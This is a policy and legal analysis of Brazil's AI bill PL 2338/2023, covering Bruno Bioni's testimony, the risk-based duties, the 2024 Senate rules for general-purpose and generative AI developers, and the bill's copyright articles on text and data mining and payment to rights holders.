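# Bruno Bioni on generative AI, foundation models and copyright in Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

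## The jurists' draft and Bioni's testimony of October 2023

Bruno Bioni is a Brazilian data-protection lawyer who helped write the draft behind Brazil's main bill on artificial intelligence, PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, a bill). A commission of jurists that the Senate appointed in 2022 wrote the draft, and the bill entered the Senate in 2023. According to the procedural record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the senators approved a rewritten version on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025.

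In those two years generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or code, reached the general public, and two questions that the jurists had barely addressed became central to the debate. The first was what the law should require of companies that build foundation models, which are large models, trained on broad data, that others adapt or build products on. The second was whether AI companies should pay for the copyrighted works they train on. Bioni has made few recorded statements on copyright, so his own words need to be kept separate from texts he approved with others and texts his organisation published.

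Bioni has a master's degree in civil law and a doctorate in commercial law from the University of São Paulo, and has written books on consent and on accountability in data protection, according to his Tech Policy Press contributor profile, *Bruno Bioni*. He represents civil society on Brazil's National Data Protection Council and is the founding director of Data Privacy Brasil, which combines a school with a research association. Before the commission existed, he spoke about an earlier AI bill, PL 21/2020, at a hearing of the Chamber of Deputies' science and technology committee. Data Privacy Brasil (2021) then published a technical note proposing changes to the bill's wording.

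### The commission and its draft

The commission had eighteen members. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, was its rapporteur. It had to prepare a replacement for three pending bills, of which PL 21/2020 was the most advanced. Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) records that at the first meeting, on 30 March 2022, Bioni said the aim was to get the most benefit from the technology while reducing its risks, and that he wanted the commission to learn from the Global South as well as the North. The members then heard more than fifty speakers in twelve panels, held an international seminar and received 102 written submissions.

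The jurists divided the drafting among five subgroups. Bioni coordinated the one on risk categories and algorithmic impact assessment, with research help from two members of Data Privacy Brasil's research association, according to the commission's final report, Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022). Mariana Valente coordinated the one on measures to encourage innovation. The article on mining protected works is among those measures, so it probably came from Valente's subgroup, though every member could take part in every group and the commission approved the whole text unanimously. Bioni therefore shares responsibility for the copyright article, but nothing in the report identifies him as its author.

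The vote took place on 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. At the closing meeting five days later, Bioni described the draft as a way to dispel supposed trade-offs. In the stenographic record, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), he argues that a law can protect people affected by automated decisions and also give companies predictable rules.

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, filed the text as a bill the next year. Pacheco (2023) wrote in *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* that the bill was based on the commission's conclusions. *Bill is presented to regulate Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*, a notice from the Brazilian law school IDP, said the bill came amid a "revolution" in general-purpose and generative systems, although the text predated most of the debate about such systems.

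### How it differed from PL 21/2020

The Chamber's bill had ten articles, most of them principles and guidelines for government. Authorities were to write specific rules for AI only when "absolutely necessary", in the wording of CyberBRICS's *Non-official Translation of the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Bill, n. 21/2020*, and each sector's regulator would act in its own field. Liability would normally depend on fault, with a stricter rule for consumer relations. The bill included transparency as a principle but gave nobody a right to contest an automated decision and listed no high-risk uses.

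PL 2338/2023 had 45 articles and two layers of rules. Articles 5 to 12 gave rights to anyone affected by an AI system, whatever the system's risk class. The later chapters imposed duties that grew heavier with the risk of the use.

The case of a rejected job applicant shows how the layers worked together. Under article 7, the applicant was entitled to know in advance that the process was automated, and under article 8 could demand a free explanation, normally within fifteen days. Articles 9 and 10 added the right to contest a result with significant effects and to ask for human review. Article 17 listed recruitment among fourteen high-risk purposes, which also included credit scoring, medical uses and border control. The companies behind the system therefore had to document it, test it and control its data for bias (article 20), carry out an algorithmic impact assessment (article 22) and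 publish the conclusions (article 26). If the system caused harm, they were liable without proof of fault (article 27). For a system outside the high-risk list, the basic rights remained, but only the general governance duties in article 19 applied. If such a system caused harm, the companies were presumed to be at fault unless they showed otherwise.

Article 14 banned a small group of uses outright, among them social scoring by the state.

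### What the text required of general-purpose systems

The bill recognised two kinds of company: suppliers, who develop a system to market it or use it in their own service, and operators, who use one in their own name. Neither definition distinguished models from systems. The Senate later replaced these two categories with developer, distributor and applicator.

Article 13 required every supplier to classify its system's risk before putting it on the market. Its first paragraph contained the bill's only rule written for general-purpose AI, which required suppliers of such systems to include in that assessment "the purposes or applications indicated", by reference to the high-risk list in article 17. The bill did not define "general-purpose" or set a threshold of size or computing power. It also did not require the builder of a model to test for dangerous capabilities, describe its training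 data publicly or give technical information to the companies that build on it.

Model developers still had some obligations. If a model counted as an AI system, its supplier had to meet the general duties of article 19, which covered security, data management against bias and the lawful use of personal data, and had to report serious incidents under article 31. The same duties applied to suppliers of any other AI system, such as a spam filter.

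Article 4's definition of an AI system as one that produces "predictions, recommendations or decisions" also fitted generative AI badly. A court could stretch those words to cover an essay or a synthetic photograph, but the rights to explanation and contestation depend on the same three terms, and it is hard to see what it would mean to contest a paragraph of generated text.

### Training data without payment

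Text and data mining is the automated copying and analysis of large bodies of works, including to train AI. Article 42 made it lawful under copyright for research organisations, journalism, museums, archives and libraries, on four conditions. The purpose could not be simply to reproduce, display or spread the original work, and the use could not exceed what that purpose required, unjustifiably harm the owners' economic interests or compete with the normal exploitation of the works. Copies had to be kept secure and only for as long as necessary.

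The second paragraph extended the exception to "other analytical activities" in AI systems, with no limit on who carried them out, provided that access to the works was legitimate and the activity did not communicate them to the public. A commercial developer could have tried to rely on this, though a publisher could have answered that a chatbot trained on its articles competes with the normal exploitation of those articles. The jurists' explanatory statement in the Senado Federal's final report limited the exception to mining without "expressive" ends, which would have helped the publisher, but the article itself omits that phrase.

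Under either reading, owners had no remuneration right, which would require AI companies to pay for the content they use. Owners received nothing if the exception applied and had only ordinary copyright law to rely on if it did not. Article 42 also did not let owners opt out of mining that met its conditions. PL 21/2020 had been even looser, since its article 5 allowed anyone to train on protected works as long as this did not affect the works' normal exploitation.

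The explanatory statement justified the exception as a way to encourage research, remove legal uncertainty and put Brazilian and foreign actors on equal terms. It also said that data should be a "common good" and circulate for machine training, without harm to rights holders, and Pacheco included that passage in the bill's justification. Bioni approved the statement as one of the eighteen members, so he shared its position. But it is weak evidence of his own view on paying authors, because it does not address that question. The Senate's 2024 payment rules started from a very different premise.

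### The hearing of 17 October 2023

By October 2023 the bill was before the CTIA, the Senate's temporary committee on AI. On the 17th the committee invited five former members of the commission to explain their draft in about ten minutes each. Bioni spoke third, by video link. What follows is his own testimony. The full transcript is in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023).

Bioni mentioned generative AI once, while listing AI's benefits and harms. The benefits he cited were precision farming and better diagnosis. The harms were unlawful arrests through facial recognition and the spread of disinformation, amplified "mainly now with the so-called generative AIs". He did not mention foundation models, training data or copyright. Mendes, who spoke before him, had raised the question of what data generative systems use.

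Bioni spent most of his time defending the bill's design, starting with the complaint that it was too detailed and that Brazil needed a law of principles. He replied that principles cannot be put into practice without procedures. A ban on discrimination would achieve nothing, he said, unless people also had rights to explanation and transparency and companies had to assess the impact of their algorithms. This is a good answer to PL 21/2020, which included a non-discrimination principle but gave individuals no means to invoke it. It does not settle how much procedure is enough, and Bioni claimed only a "minimum".

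On the link between risk and rights, Bioni said that some risks, such as cognitive manipulation, were non-negotiable. For others, he argued, the duty of care should depend on context, even when the underlying technology is the same. His most important example was an AI tool that filters CVs, which affects a person's access to work. The same technology, "sometimes trained under the same technical parameters", may simply automate a website's chatbot.

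Bioni added that the bill avoided fixed definitions of high or excessive risk because the technology changes. The authority could reclassify uses, but it had to involve business, civil society and academia, which he said would make it harder for any one interest to capture. Article 18 supports him in substance, since it required public consultation, a public hearing and an impact analysis before any change to the list. In Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), Mendes stresses to the commission in December 2022 that the list of high-risk uses was not merely illustrative, so that companies could know where they stood. Her point is in some tension with Bioni's, because the more readily an authority revises such a list, the less certainty it gives. Bioni conceded that the bill should spell out better how the future regulator would account for its own actions.

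Bioni called it a trap to think that a central authority must rival the sector regulators. He said the authority would set minimum standards for all sectors, and individual regulators, such as those for health or finance, could set higher ones. Articles 33 and 34 follow that plan.

Bioni closed by recalling that Brazil's data protection law had moved forward once everyone accepted one bill as the starting point and refined it. He said PL 2338/2023 should now be that starting point for AI. He also argued that regulation was compatible with innovation, which he compared to a marathon rather than a hundred-metre sprint. Without basic guarantees, he said, people would lose trust in the technology and adopt it less. He offered no data for the claim about trust, and the other side plausibly worried that compliance costs would fall hardest on small firms.

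### Maranhão on foundation models

Eduardo Gomes, the committee's rapporteur, remarked after Bioni's testimony that criticism of the draft had so far been too generic to act on. Juliano Maranhão, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, responded by devoting his time to the economics of foundation models. He said that firms had previously built specialised models independently, but that AI was becoming an ecosystem with three stages: providing infrastructure (computing power, experts and data), building or fine-tuning foundation models, and applying them. Because building a large model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, he said, Brazil had to decide whether it wanted only to apply other countries' models or to make its own, perhaps starting with Portuguese.

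He thought neither bill would help with that choice, because neither removed the obstacles to investment. He proposed making public procurement more flexible, using existing public funds for computing capacity and databases, and making it easier for universities and industry to cooperate. The commission had discussed such rules but left them out.

Unlike Bioni, Maranhão also touched on copyright. He argued that legislators should let the courts develop the question of who is the author of an AI-generated work, rather than decide it in advance. He did not discuss the separate question of payment for the works that go into a model, and he did not ask for new duties on model developers. He said foundation models might affect the division of roles among suppliers, operators and users, but he did not consider this crucial.

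### A model with no fixed use

Bioni's comparison of the CV filter and the chatbot works well once someone has chosen how a system will be used. A foundation model reaches the market before that choice and may end up in both products. If duties depend only on use, they fall on the firm that screens the applicants, but the model's developer may have the information needed to meet them, such as how the training data were selected.

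Article 13 was meant to close this gap by using the purposes that the supplier indicated. A supplier that named recruitment would bring its system into the high-risk class. A supplier that named no specific purpose would probably keep its system out of that class, which gives suppliers a reason to be vague. The authority could reclassify the system, but only afterwards.

Bioni attributed disinformation to generative AI, but disinformation is not among the fourteen purposes in article 17. A text generator could therefore amplify it on a large scale without entering the high-risk class. Disinformation also need not involve any decision about an identifiable person who could contest that decision.

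Bioni's argument in his testimony for revisable classes leaves room for an authority to reach general-purpose models, because several of the criteria in article 18 for extending the list, including large-scale deployment and low transparency, describe a system without reference to its purpose. Article 3 already contained a principle of preventing and mitigating "systemic risks", including those from unintended uses and unforeseen effects, but the original text attached no specific procedure for general-purpose models to it. By Bioni's reasoning about principles, that was a defect, and the natural remedy would be to require developers to assess such risks before release. This is an inference, as he did not propose such a duty at the hearing.

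The last speaker, Thiago Sombra, came closer to proposing one. Citing the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale, he suggested that watermarks and labels along the chain of AI developers could show where one company's role ended and another's began, which would help set the limits of each company's liability. In later drafts, the senators addressed that chain directly.

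## Duties for developers of general-purpose and generative AI, 2023 to 2024

Bioni left foundation models out of his October 2023 testimony, but soon afterwards he co-wrote a report with a chapter on them. *Temas centrais de regulação de IA* (Bioni, Garrote and Guedes, 2023) compared Brazilian bills with foreign laws, proposals and guidelines on three themes: risk-based regulation, algorithmic impact assessment and generative AI. According to its English summary, Data Privacy Brasil's *Key Themes in AI Regulation*, the report analysed more than 20 sources, mainly to map the debate.

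Bioni, Marina Garrote and Paula Guedes, a researcher at Data Privacy Brasil, all signed the report, which does not divide authorship by chapter. According to a footnote, Garrote contributed in May and June 2023, especially to the part on risk. The generative AI chapter discusses an American executive order of 30 October, so Bioni and Guedes probably wrote its final version.

### What the report recommended

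Bioni and colleagues treat generative AI as a stress test that the existing bills could pass with some changes. They reject what they call an alarmist narrative that generative AI had made the bills useless.

Bioni and colleagues found no agreed definition of general-purpose or generative AI. China's rules of July 2023 defined generative AI by what it produces. In December 2022, the Council of the EU defined a general-purpose system by its provider's intention that it perform general functions, such as translation or image recognition. The European Parliament's 2023 text defined such a system by whether people could adapt it to uses it wasn't specifically designed for, and added a separate definition of foundation models. Bioni and colleagues treated all these terms as equivalent because the models raise similar regulatory questions. That is reasonable in a survey but riskier in a statute,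 where a duty on one class can miss systems in the other. For example, a model that only composes music is generative but not general-purpose.

Bioni and colleagues worried more that risk-based rules depend on how a system is used, which the developer of a language model often cannot foresee. They discussed several partial remedies. Lawmakers could write specific rules for general-purpose AI. They could require companies to assess reasonably foreseeable risks as well as known ones, on the precautionary principle that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. They could also define the roles in the supply chain more precisely and require the original developer to cooperate with those who build on its model.

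Article 24 of the original PL 2338/2023 already included reasonably expected risks, but it governed the algorithmic impact assessment, which was required only for high-risk systems. A general-purpose model might not be classified as high-risk. The European Parliament's article 28b, by contrast, put duties on providers of all foundation models, whatever the model's risk class.

The legal scholar Philipp Hacker had objected that article 28b would in practice treat all such models as high-risk and make them unviable. Bioni and colleagues accepted that the assessment was burdensome and that parts of it might have to change. But they replied that the models already posed specific risks, including disinformation, discrimination, weaker competition, environmental damage and harm to copyright, and that these alone would justify assessment and mitigation. They also cited a recital in which the Parliament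 denied that the special duties made a model high-risk. This does not really answer Hacker, who objected to the burden of the duties, not the label. The argument from existing risks is stronger and is the chapter's clearest recommendation. It goes beyond Bioni's testimony, in which the duty of care depended on context.

On other points, the chapter only describes the debate. It covers the watermarks in the American order, Canada's voluntary code, and a proposal by Luciano Floridi and colleagues to audit the company, the model and the application separately. It does not say that Brazil should adopt any of these, and it contains no draft article.

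### The substitute text of June 2024

Eduardo Gomes, the CTIA's rapporteur, presented his report and substitute text on 18 June 2024. The substitute text, in *Parecer* (Gomes, 2024), had a section on general-purpose and generative AI, which the jurists' draft lacked.

Article 4 added "content" to the possible outputs of an AI system, which brought generated text and images clearly within the law. It defined a general-purpose AI system as one based on a model trained on large-scale databases and able to serve many purposes, including some it was not specifically developed for. It defined generative AI as a model specifically intended to generate or significantly modify text, images, audio, video or software code. The article also introduced the roles of developer, distributor and applicator.

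Article 12 required developers and applicators to carry out a preliminary assessment of a system's risk and keep the record for five years. Developers of general-purpose systems had to consider reasonably expected uses. This largely closed a gap in the jurists' draft, which had covered only the purposes a supplier indicated.

The main duties were in article 32. Before releasing a general-purpose model, its developer had to:

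- show through tests and analysis that it had identified, reduced and mitigated reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, the integrity of information and the democratic process;
- document the risks it could not mitigate, along with environmental and social impacts;
- use only datasets collected and processed lawfully and under adequate data governance;
- design the model for appropriate performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility and security, and evaluate these;
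- reduce the use of energy and resources;
- write technical documentation and usable instructions for later developers and applicators.

These duties applied even to free and open-source models. Developers had to keep the technical documentation available to the authority for ten years. Article 33 required developers who offered a model as a service, for example through a programming interface, to cooperate with the other companies in the chain while the service lasted. Article 34 allowed the data protection authority, ANPD, to simplify all these duties according to risk and the state of the art.

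Article 19 required systems that generated synthetic content to include an identifier, as far as the state of the art allowed, so that others could check the content's authenticity or origin.

The June text therefore contained each of the remedies in the 2023 report. This is weak evidence of Bioni's influence, because both texts drew on the same European model. Article 32 closely follows article 28b as Bioni and colleagues summarise it, but omits the quality-management system, registration in a public database and the involvement of outside experts. Bioni later argued against copying foreign models, in *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA* (Bioni, Mendes and Almeida, 2025).

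Article 32 covered only general-purpose models. Senator Alessandro Vieira proposed adding generative AI, but Gomes rejected the amendment without giving a reason. The developer of a music generator would have had to label its output but not test the model for foreseeable risks before release.

### July to December

The committee held three more hearings in early July. The revised text in Gomes's *Complementação de voto* kept the main duties, now in article 30, but cut the period for keeping documentation from ten years to five and extended the instructions to everyone in the chain, including distributors. A new paragraph in article 13 required developers to take measures to curb the use of their systems for prohibited purposes, so the developer of a language model would have to consider what users might do with it. However, the same article now tied several bans to a system's purpose, whereas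 the June text had also covered some harmful effects.

The version of the bill that the CTIA approved on 5 December defined systemic risk, which the June and July texts had not done. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, an analysis of that version by Rafael Zanatta and Mariana Rielli (2024) for Data Privacy Brasil, describes systemic risk as arising from possible significant adverse effects of general-purpose or generative AI on individual and social fundamental rights. Bioni did not sign the analysis.

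The late changes mostly reduced the burden on companies. According to a Senado Federal committee report, there was another hearing on 4 September, and Gomes presented a new version on 28 November. Zanatta and Rielli say that this version moved away from stricter obligations for high-risk activities. Gomes published a further supplement on 3 December. Under the text approved on 5 December, companies "may" conduct a preliminary assessment, which the June and July texts had required. A company could still use the results to show that it complied with the law. The labelling duty remained, but it now depended on the context of use and later regulation as well as the state of the art.

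The most important change concerned testing before release. According to Zanatta and Rielli, who compared the November and December versions, the senators removed a sentence requiring the developer of a generative AI system to take measures, before commercial release, for the "identification, analysis, and mitigation of reasonably foreseeable risks", including risks to fundamental rights, the environment, the integrity of information and freedom of expression. By November, a version of the June duty covered generative AI, as Vieira had wanted, but it lasted only days in that form.

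The general duty on generative AI disappeared, but developers may still have had to look for foreseeable risks. High-risk systems still needed an algorithmic impact assessment that covered risks to fundamental rights and measures to mitigate them. The new definition of systemic risk also suggests that the senators were narrowing the duty rather than abolishing it, since defining a category of general-purpose and generative AI risk would serve little purpose unless some obligation depended on it. Zanatta and Rielli do not say what that obligation was. Duties would have shrunk most for generative systems that were neither high-risk nor covered by the systemic risk definition.

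The bill's coverage of disinformation, the one harm Bioni had linked to generative AI in his testimony, also shrank. Article 15 of the June text had made risk to the integrity of information a criterion for adding new high-risk uses. According to Zanatta and Rielli, Gomes removed that criterion in December in the name of freedom of expression. A new article 77 left rules on the circulation of online content to separate legislation.

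Zanatta and Rielli called the loss of the pre-release duty a "substantial change", but they welcomed the text as a whole and urged the Senate to pass it, which it did on 10 December. This was a political judgment about a compromise, and it is in some tension with the 2023 report, in which Bioni and his co-authors thought that the existing risks justified assessing these models. Some of the new vocabulary lasted, and Chamber of Deputies slides shown there in September 2025 quote the definition of generative AI in the same words as the June text.

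### Objections to the duties

Most of the recorded objections are in senators' amendments. In his reports, Gomes names the senators but not any companies behind them, so the amendments are only indirect evidence of what industry wanted.

Senators Laércio Oliveira and Mecias de Jesus wanted to delete the definition of generative AI. They argued that it was so broad that it would cover trivial automated decisions and obstruct everyday uses. Gomes replied that it matched international practice, including the OECD's, and that a different definition would make Brazilian law harder to reconcile with other countries' laws. The 2023 report only partly supports him, since Bioni and colleagues had found no consensus on the term. Still, the senators' objection was weak, because the definition covers models "specifically" intended to generate content, and a program that approves a payment is not such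 a model.

The same two senators wanted only developers to carry out the algorithmic impact assessment, on the grounds that developers understood their own technology best. Applicators would answer, at most, for changes they made themselves. Gomes partly accepted this. He exempted distributors but kept the duty on applicators, because they control how a system is used and may reconfigure it or add data. Bioni and colleagues had already argued that duties should vary along the chain, and had described the European Parliament's heavier duties for original developers. Their position is compatible with Gomes's, though they wrote before the amendments.

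Senator Efraim Filho proposed a computing-power threshold that would have limited the rules to larger systems. The figure in Gomes's report is ten floating-point operations per second, which any phone exceeds, so an exponent is probably missing. Gomes rejected the proposal because a fixed technical figure would become obsolete. Neither the 2023 report's generative AI chapter nor Zanatta and Rielli's analysis takes a position on such a threshold. Gomes's objection is fair, but a regulator could update the figure, and without a threshold small developers have to rely on ANPD to simplify their duties.

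Senator Izalci Lucas went further and proposed limiting the whole law to high-risk systems, which Gomes also rejected. Bioni's best answer to this proposal is the one he and his co-authors had given Hacker, that general-purpose models pose risks before anyone puts them to a high-risk use. Gomes did accept another of Lucas's amendments, which revised the duties in article 32 to promote Brazilian innovation. The amendment altered an item VII, but the June version of the article ends at item VI, so the change probably removed a requirement.

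In July, Gomes rejected two more amendments to the duties on general-purpose models. He grouped them with amendments on impact assessments and defended public scrutiny in general terms, without discussing models. A later Senado Federal report lists an amendment that would have deleted the rules on preliminary assessment. The December text kept the assessment but made it optional, which gave opponents much of what they wanted.

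Many of these amendments rested on the argument that heavy duties would slow innovation. Gomes records that the federal audit court had given a similar warning about excessive or premature regulation. Bioni and colleagues answered that the real choice was between innovation that strengthens democracy and innovation that corrodes it. This explains why they favoured regulation, but it does not address what the tests would cost a developer or whether a small Brazilian company could afford them. For Data Privacy Brasil, Zanatta and Rielli argued against a law of principles only, which much of the private sector had wanted, making much the same case as Bioni had in October 2023. Their argument supports regulating uses but does not settle what a model's developer should do before release.

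### One model, three companies

The June text in Gomes shows how the duties would be divided among three companies if one built a language model, another distributed it, and the third used it to screen job applicants.

The first company, the developer, must consider recruitment in its preliminary assessment, because it can reasonably expect customers to use a language model to sort CVs. Before release, it must test for foreseeable risks such as discrimination, document any that remain, check that it obtained its training data lawfully, and write instructions. If it sells access through an API, it must also cooperate with the other two companies.

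The bill is less clear on whether the developer must also meet the stricter duties for high-risk systems in article 18, which include representative training data and automatic logs. Article 14 defines such systems as those "developed and used" for the listed purposes. The developer could argue that it built a general tool and that only its customer chose to use it for recruitment. The authority could reply that article 12 required the developer to foresee that use.

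As distributor, the second company must make sure the system meets the governance measures for high-risk AI before putting it into circulation. It does not have to carry out an impact assessment. If it adapted the model for recruitment and sold the result under its own brand, it would probably become a developer and take on a developer's duties.

The third company, the applicator, is in the clearest position because article 14 lists candidate screening as high-risk. The company must appoint someone responsible for governance, document how it uses the system, keep logs, manage data to prevent bias and carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. The assessment's conclusions are public, subject to trade-secret protection. The company must also tell applicants that they are dealing with an AI system. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation, contest the result and seek human review. Article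 16 exempts intermediate tools that do not influence the decision, so a program that only put every CV into the same format would not be classed as high-risk.

By December, much of this still applied to the third company. In Zanatta and Rielli's account, recruitment was still high-risk, and applicants kept their rights to an explanation, to contest decisions and to human review. The preliminary assessment was now optional. The developer "or" applicator that introduced the system or put it into circulation had to carry out the impact assessment, with duties that depended on each company's role. The "or" gives the two companies some room to argue over which of them should do it. If the applicator does it, it may ask the developer for the information it needs, such as how the model was tested for bias, but the developer can withhold trade secrets.

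## Payment for copyrighted training data in the Senate text of 2024

The jurists' draft allowed research and cultural bodies to mine protected works without paying. In 2024 the senators kept a narrower version of that exception and added a duty to pay for most other uses. The debate about copyright in the AI bills centred on text and data mining until April 2024, when the drafts began to cover transparency, opt-outs and remuneration, according to *Regulating AI and Copyright in Brazil*, an article on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog that draws on work at the Brazilian Copyright Institute.

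### The creators' campaign

On 8 April 2024, organisations from music, film and television, publishing, drama and journalism wrote to the senators. Sydney Sanches, president of the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers, and Paulo Rosa, president of the record producers' association Pro-Música Brasil, signed for all of them. In the letter, Pro-Música Brasil (2024) and the other organisations asked that rights holders have the exclusive power to consent to the use of their works in AI training, to control that use and to receive payment for it.

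Their most important request was for a rule that would have required developers to obtain permission before mining a work. They opposed any new exception to copyright, but said that if the senators insisted on one, it should never cover commercial training. They also wanted developers to be liable without proof of fault and to bear the burden of proof, and AI output to have no intellectual property protection.

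The letter argued that using protected material normally requires a licence and that AI companies had ignored this on a massive scale. It also made a nationalist argument that foreign technology companies were taking Brazil's culture and giving nothing back to creators or the country. It claimed an "enormous loss" for the creative industries but gave no figures. In a later article, Rosa (2024) described the main AI companies as well-financed global giants and said that regulation was what the cultural sector had left to protect itself. That description fits Google or Microsoft, but not a small Brazilian developer, who would face the same rules.

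Well-known artists then joined the campaign. The procedural record of Pacheco's bill shows that the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat spoke at the committee's hearing of 3 July, alongside representatives of children's authors, dubbing actors and Google Brasil. By December, according to Zanatta and Rielli, Chico Buarque, Caetano Veloso, Milton Nascimento and the actress Fernanda Torres had signed a letter to the senators. The Responsible AI Front, a group from the audiovisual sector, called for attribution, fair pay and a right to oppose uses contrary to their works. Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais* reports that another group of artists met Pacheco in the Senate on the day of the final vote.

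The campaign probably influenced the text. In the committee's transcript of 5 December, published by Senado Federal, the chair, Carlos Viana, says the text met very old demands of artists and copyright holders, and Gomes especially thanks the artists who had entered the debate. But creators did not get the prior authorisation they had asked for in April.

### The amendment to remove copyright

Gomes's version of 28 November added copyright to the foundations of the law in article 2, as he notes in the accompanying report. On 2 December the committee received amendment 151 from Senator Marcos Rogério, the opposition leader, who wanted to remove copyright from the bill entirely. He argued that the subject was complex and needed more detailed analysis than a general debate about AI could provide.

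Zanatta and Rielli say that Gomes rejected the amendment, but Gomes listed it as partially accepted in his report of 3 December and repeated this when he read out his changes two days later. Zanatta and Rielli are right in substance, because the whole copyright section stayed in the bill. The partial acceptance can only refer to wording changes, which Gomes described as balancing the affected sectors without unduly restricting copyright. He did not say which changes responded to Marcos Rogério.

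It was one of twelve copyright amendments that Gomes dealt with in that report. He accepted one in full and seven in part, and rejected four, including amendment 161, by Senator Mecias de Jesus. That amendment's text, published by Senado Federal, would have opened the mining exemption to AI research or development without restricting it to scientific and cultural bodies. Commercial developers could then have used the exemption, which would have greatly weakened the duty to pay.

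The committee approved the bill after the party blocs reached an agreement, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). In another article, Brasil de Fato reported that Marcos Rogério said he was content with the rapporteur's work, although some points still needed care. His main concern was freedom of expression, on which Gomes had made larger concessions. The full Senate passed the copyright section with the rest of the bill on 10 December, after Gomes recommended rejecting every remaining amendment.

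### Articles 62 to 66

Gandelman (2026), in *Indicação 76/2026*, a motion to the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers, reproduces the five articles as the Senate passed them.

Article 62 requires a developer that uses protected content to publish a summary of that content on an easily accessible website. The duty covers mining, training, retraining, testing, validation and application. It is subject to trade secret protection, and a later regulation will settle the details, so the article leaves open whether a developer must list individual works or may give a general description such as "Brazilian news sites". The creators had asked to know in advance which works a developer would use, but the summary covers works it has already used. A developer that published nothing would risk the bill's general penalties, which in Gomes's December text included fines of up to R$50 million per infringement.

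Article 63 contains the exemption. Scientific, research and educational institutions, museums, public archives and libraries may mine protected works to research and develop AI systems, provided that:

- they obtained access lawfully;
- they have no commercial purpose;
- they use no more than they need, without harming the holders' economic interests or competing with the normal exploitation of the works.

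Exempt institutions must store copies securely and only for as long as necessary, and they may not display or distribute the works. An institution loses the exemption if it has ties to a for-profit supplier of AI systems, for example through control or shareholding. The article also allows public and private bodies to mine works to combat copyright infringement.

The exception in the Senate text is much narrower than the jurists' exception. The senators removed journalism from the list of beneficiaries and dropped the clause that a commercial developer might have relied on.

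Article 64 gives rights holders a right to forbid any use of their content in AI development that falls outside the exemption. If a holder objects only after training, the company may still have to pay damages for its earlier use of the content. The article does not specify how to object, how quickly a company must respond or what should happen to a model already trained on the work. Mecias de Jesus proposed in *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)* that holders should be able to object easily, for each work and by automated means, but the article as passed does not include his paragraph.

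The text also leaves unclear whether a developer may use a work when the copyright holder has not objected. A developer could read article 64 as allowing this if the developer pays. A publisher could reply that ordinary copyright law still requires a licence, and that article 65 itself refers to direct "authorisation". The April letter would have settled the question in the publisher's favour.

Article 65 creates the remuneration right by requiring any AI agent (a developer, distributor or applicator) to pay for the protected content it uses in mining, training or development. Rights holders must have a real opportunity to negotiate, directly or collectively through the associations that the copyright law recognises, and they may choose to charge nothing. The calculation must be reasonable and proportionate, and take account of the company's size and how far the AI's output competes with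 the original works. The article also refers to Civil Code rules on good faith and excessively burdensome contracts, which might help a party that had accepted a very unequal deal.

Article 65 sets no rate, minimum or formula, and names nobody to decide the amount if the parties disagree. A holder who negotiates directly does not have to wait for further regulation, which suggests that collective payment may have to.

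Article 66 requires AI systems that use a person's image or voice to respect that person's personality rights. It matters most to people such as dubbing actors, whose voices a system could imitate.

### Who may claim payment

The first paragraph of article 65 limits payment to Brazilian rights holders and foreigners who live in Brazil, and to people in countries that protect Brazilians' rights "in terms equivalent to this article". The bill forbids charging where there is no reciprocity. Zanatta and Rielli mention only holders who live in Brazil, so their summary makes the right look narrower than it is.

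Under the reciprocity test, a newspaper in Lisbon could claim payment only if Portugal gave Brazilian newspapers an equivalent right to payment for AI training. Ordinary copyright protection would probably not be enough.

This rule prevents Brazilian companies from paying foreign publishers whose countries would pay Brazilians nothing. It also makes Brazilian works more expensive to train on than many foreign ones, an odd result for a law meant to support national culture. The difference may be smaller in practice, because article 64 has no residence or reciprocity condition, so a foreign rights holder who cannot charge for the use can still forbid it.

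A foreign publisher might also challenge the restriction. Article 2 of the Brazilian copyright law, Presidência da República's *Lei nº 9.610, de 19 de fevereiro de 1998* (1998), gives foreigners who live abroad the protection of the treaties in force in Brazil. Article 65 of the bill cites only the reciprocity paragraph of article 2. The bill leaves the courts to decide whether the treaties cover a new right to payment for AI training.

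### One newspaper archive, three users

Suppose a newspaper in Recife owns the rights to its archive, part of which is behind a paywall. A multinational, a Brazilian start-up and a public university each want to train a language model on the archive.

The multinational must publish a summary of the protected content it used, although the newspaper may not recognise its own archive if the summary is vague. If the newspaper objects, the company must leave the archive out. Otherwise it must pay, because the newspaper is Brazilian and the company plans to sell its model, and the exemption does not cover commercial training. The location of the company's headquarters makes no difference. The price should be higher because of the company's size and any chatbot answers that replace visits to the newspaper's site. The weak point is that the copyright articles do not say whether they apply to copying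 on servers abroad.

The start-up has the same obligations to publish a summary, respect an objection and pay. Article 65 lets it argue for a lower price but does not exempt it. Article 67 of Gomes's December text requires sector regulators to set different criteria for small companies' systems, but it does not mention copyright payments. The start-up's position is less clear if it buys access to the multinational's model and never trains on the archive itself. It would probably owe nothing for the original training. But if its product retrieved the newspaper's articles to answer questions, it might have to pay for that use, because the bill's definition of development includes "application".

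If the university meets the conditions of article 63, it does not have to pay and the newspaper cannot forbid the use. The university still needs lawful access, so it would probably need a subscription for the paywalled part. Wolters Kluwer's article criticises this requirement because it makes a licence necessary in practice, even for research. The university would also lose the exemption if it trained the model for commercial purposes or if the multinational controlled its laboratory. The effect of a donation of computing power is harder to predict because the bill excludes institutions "linked" to AI suppliers without defining "linked".

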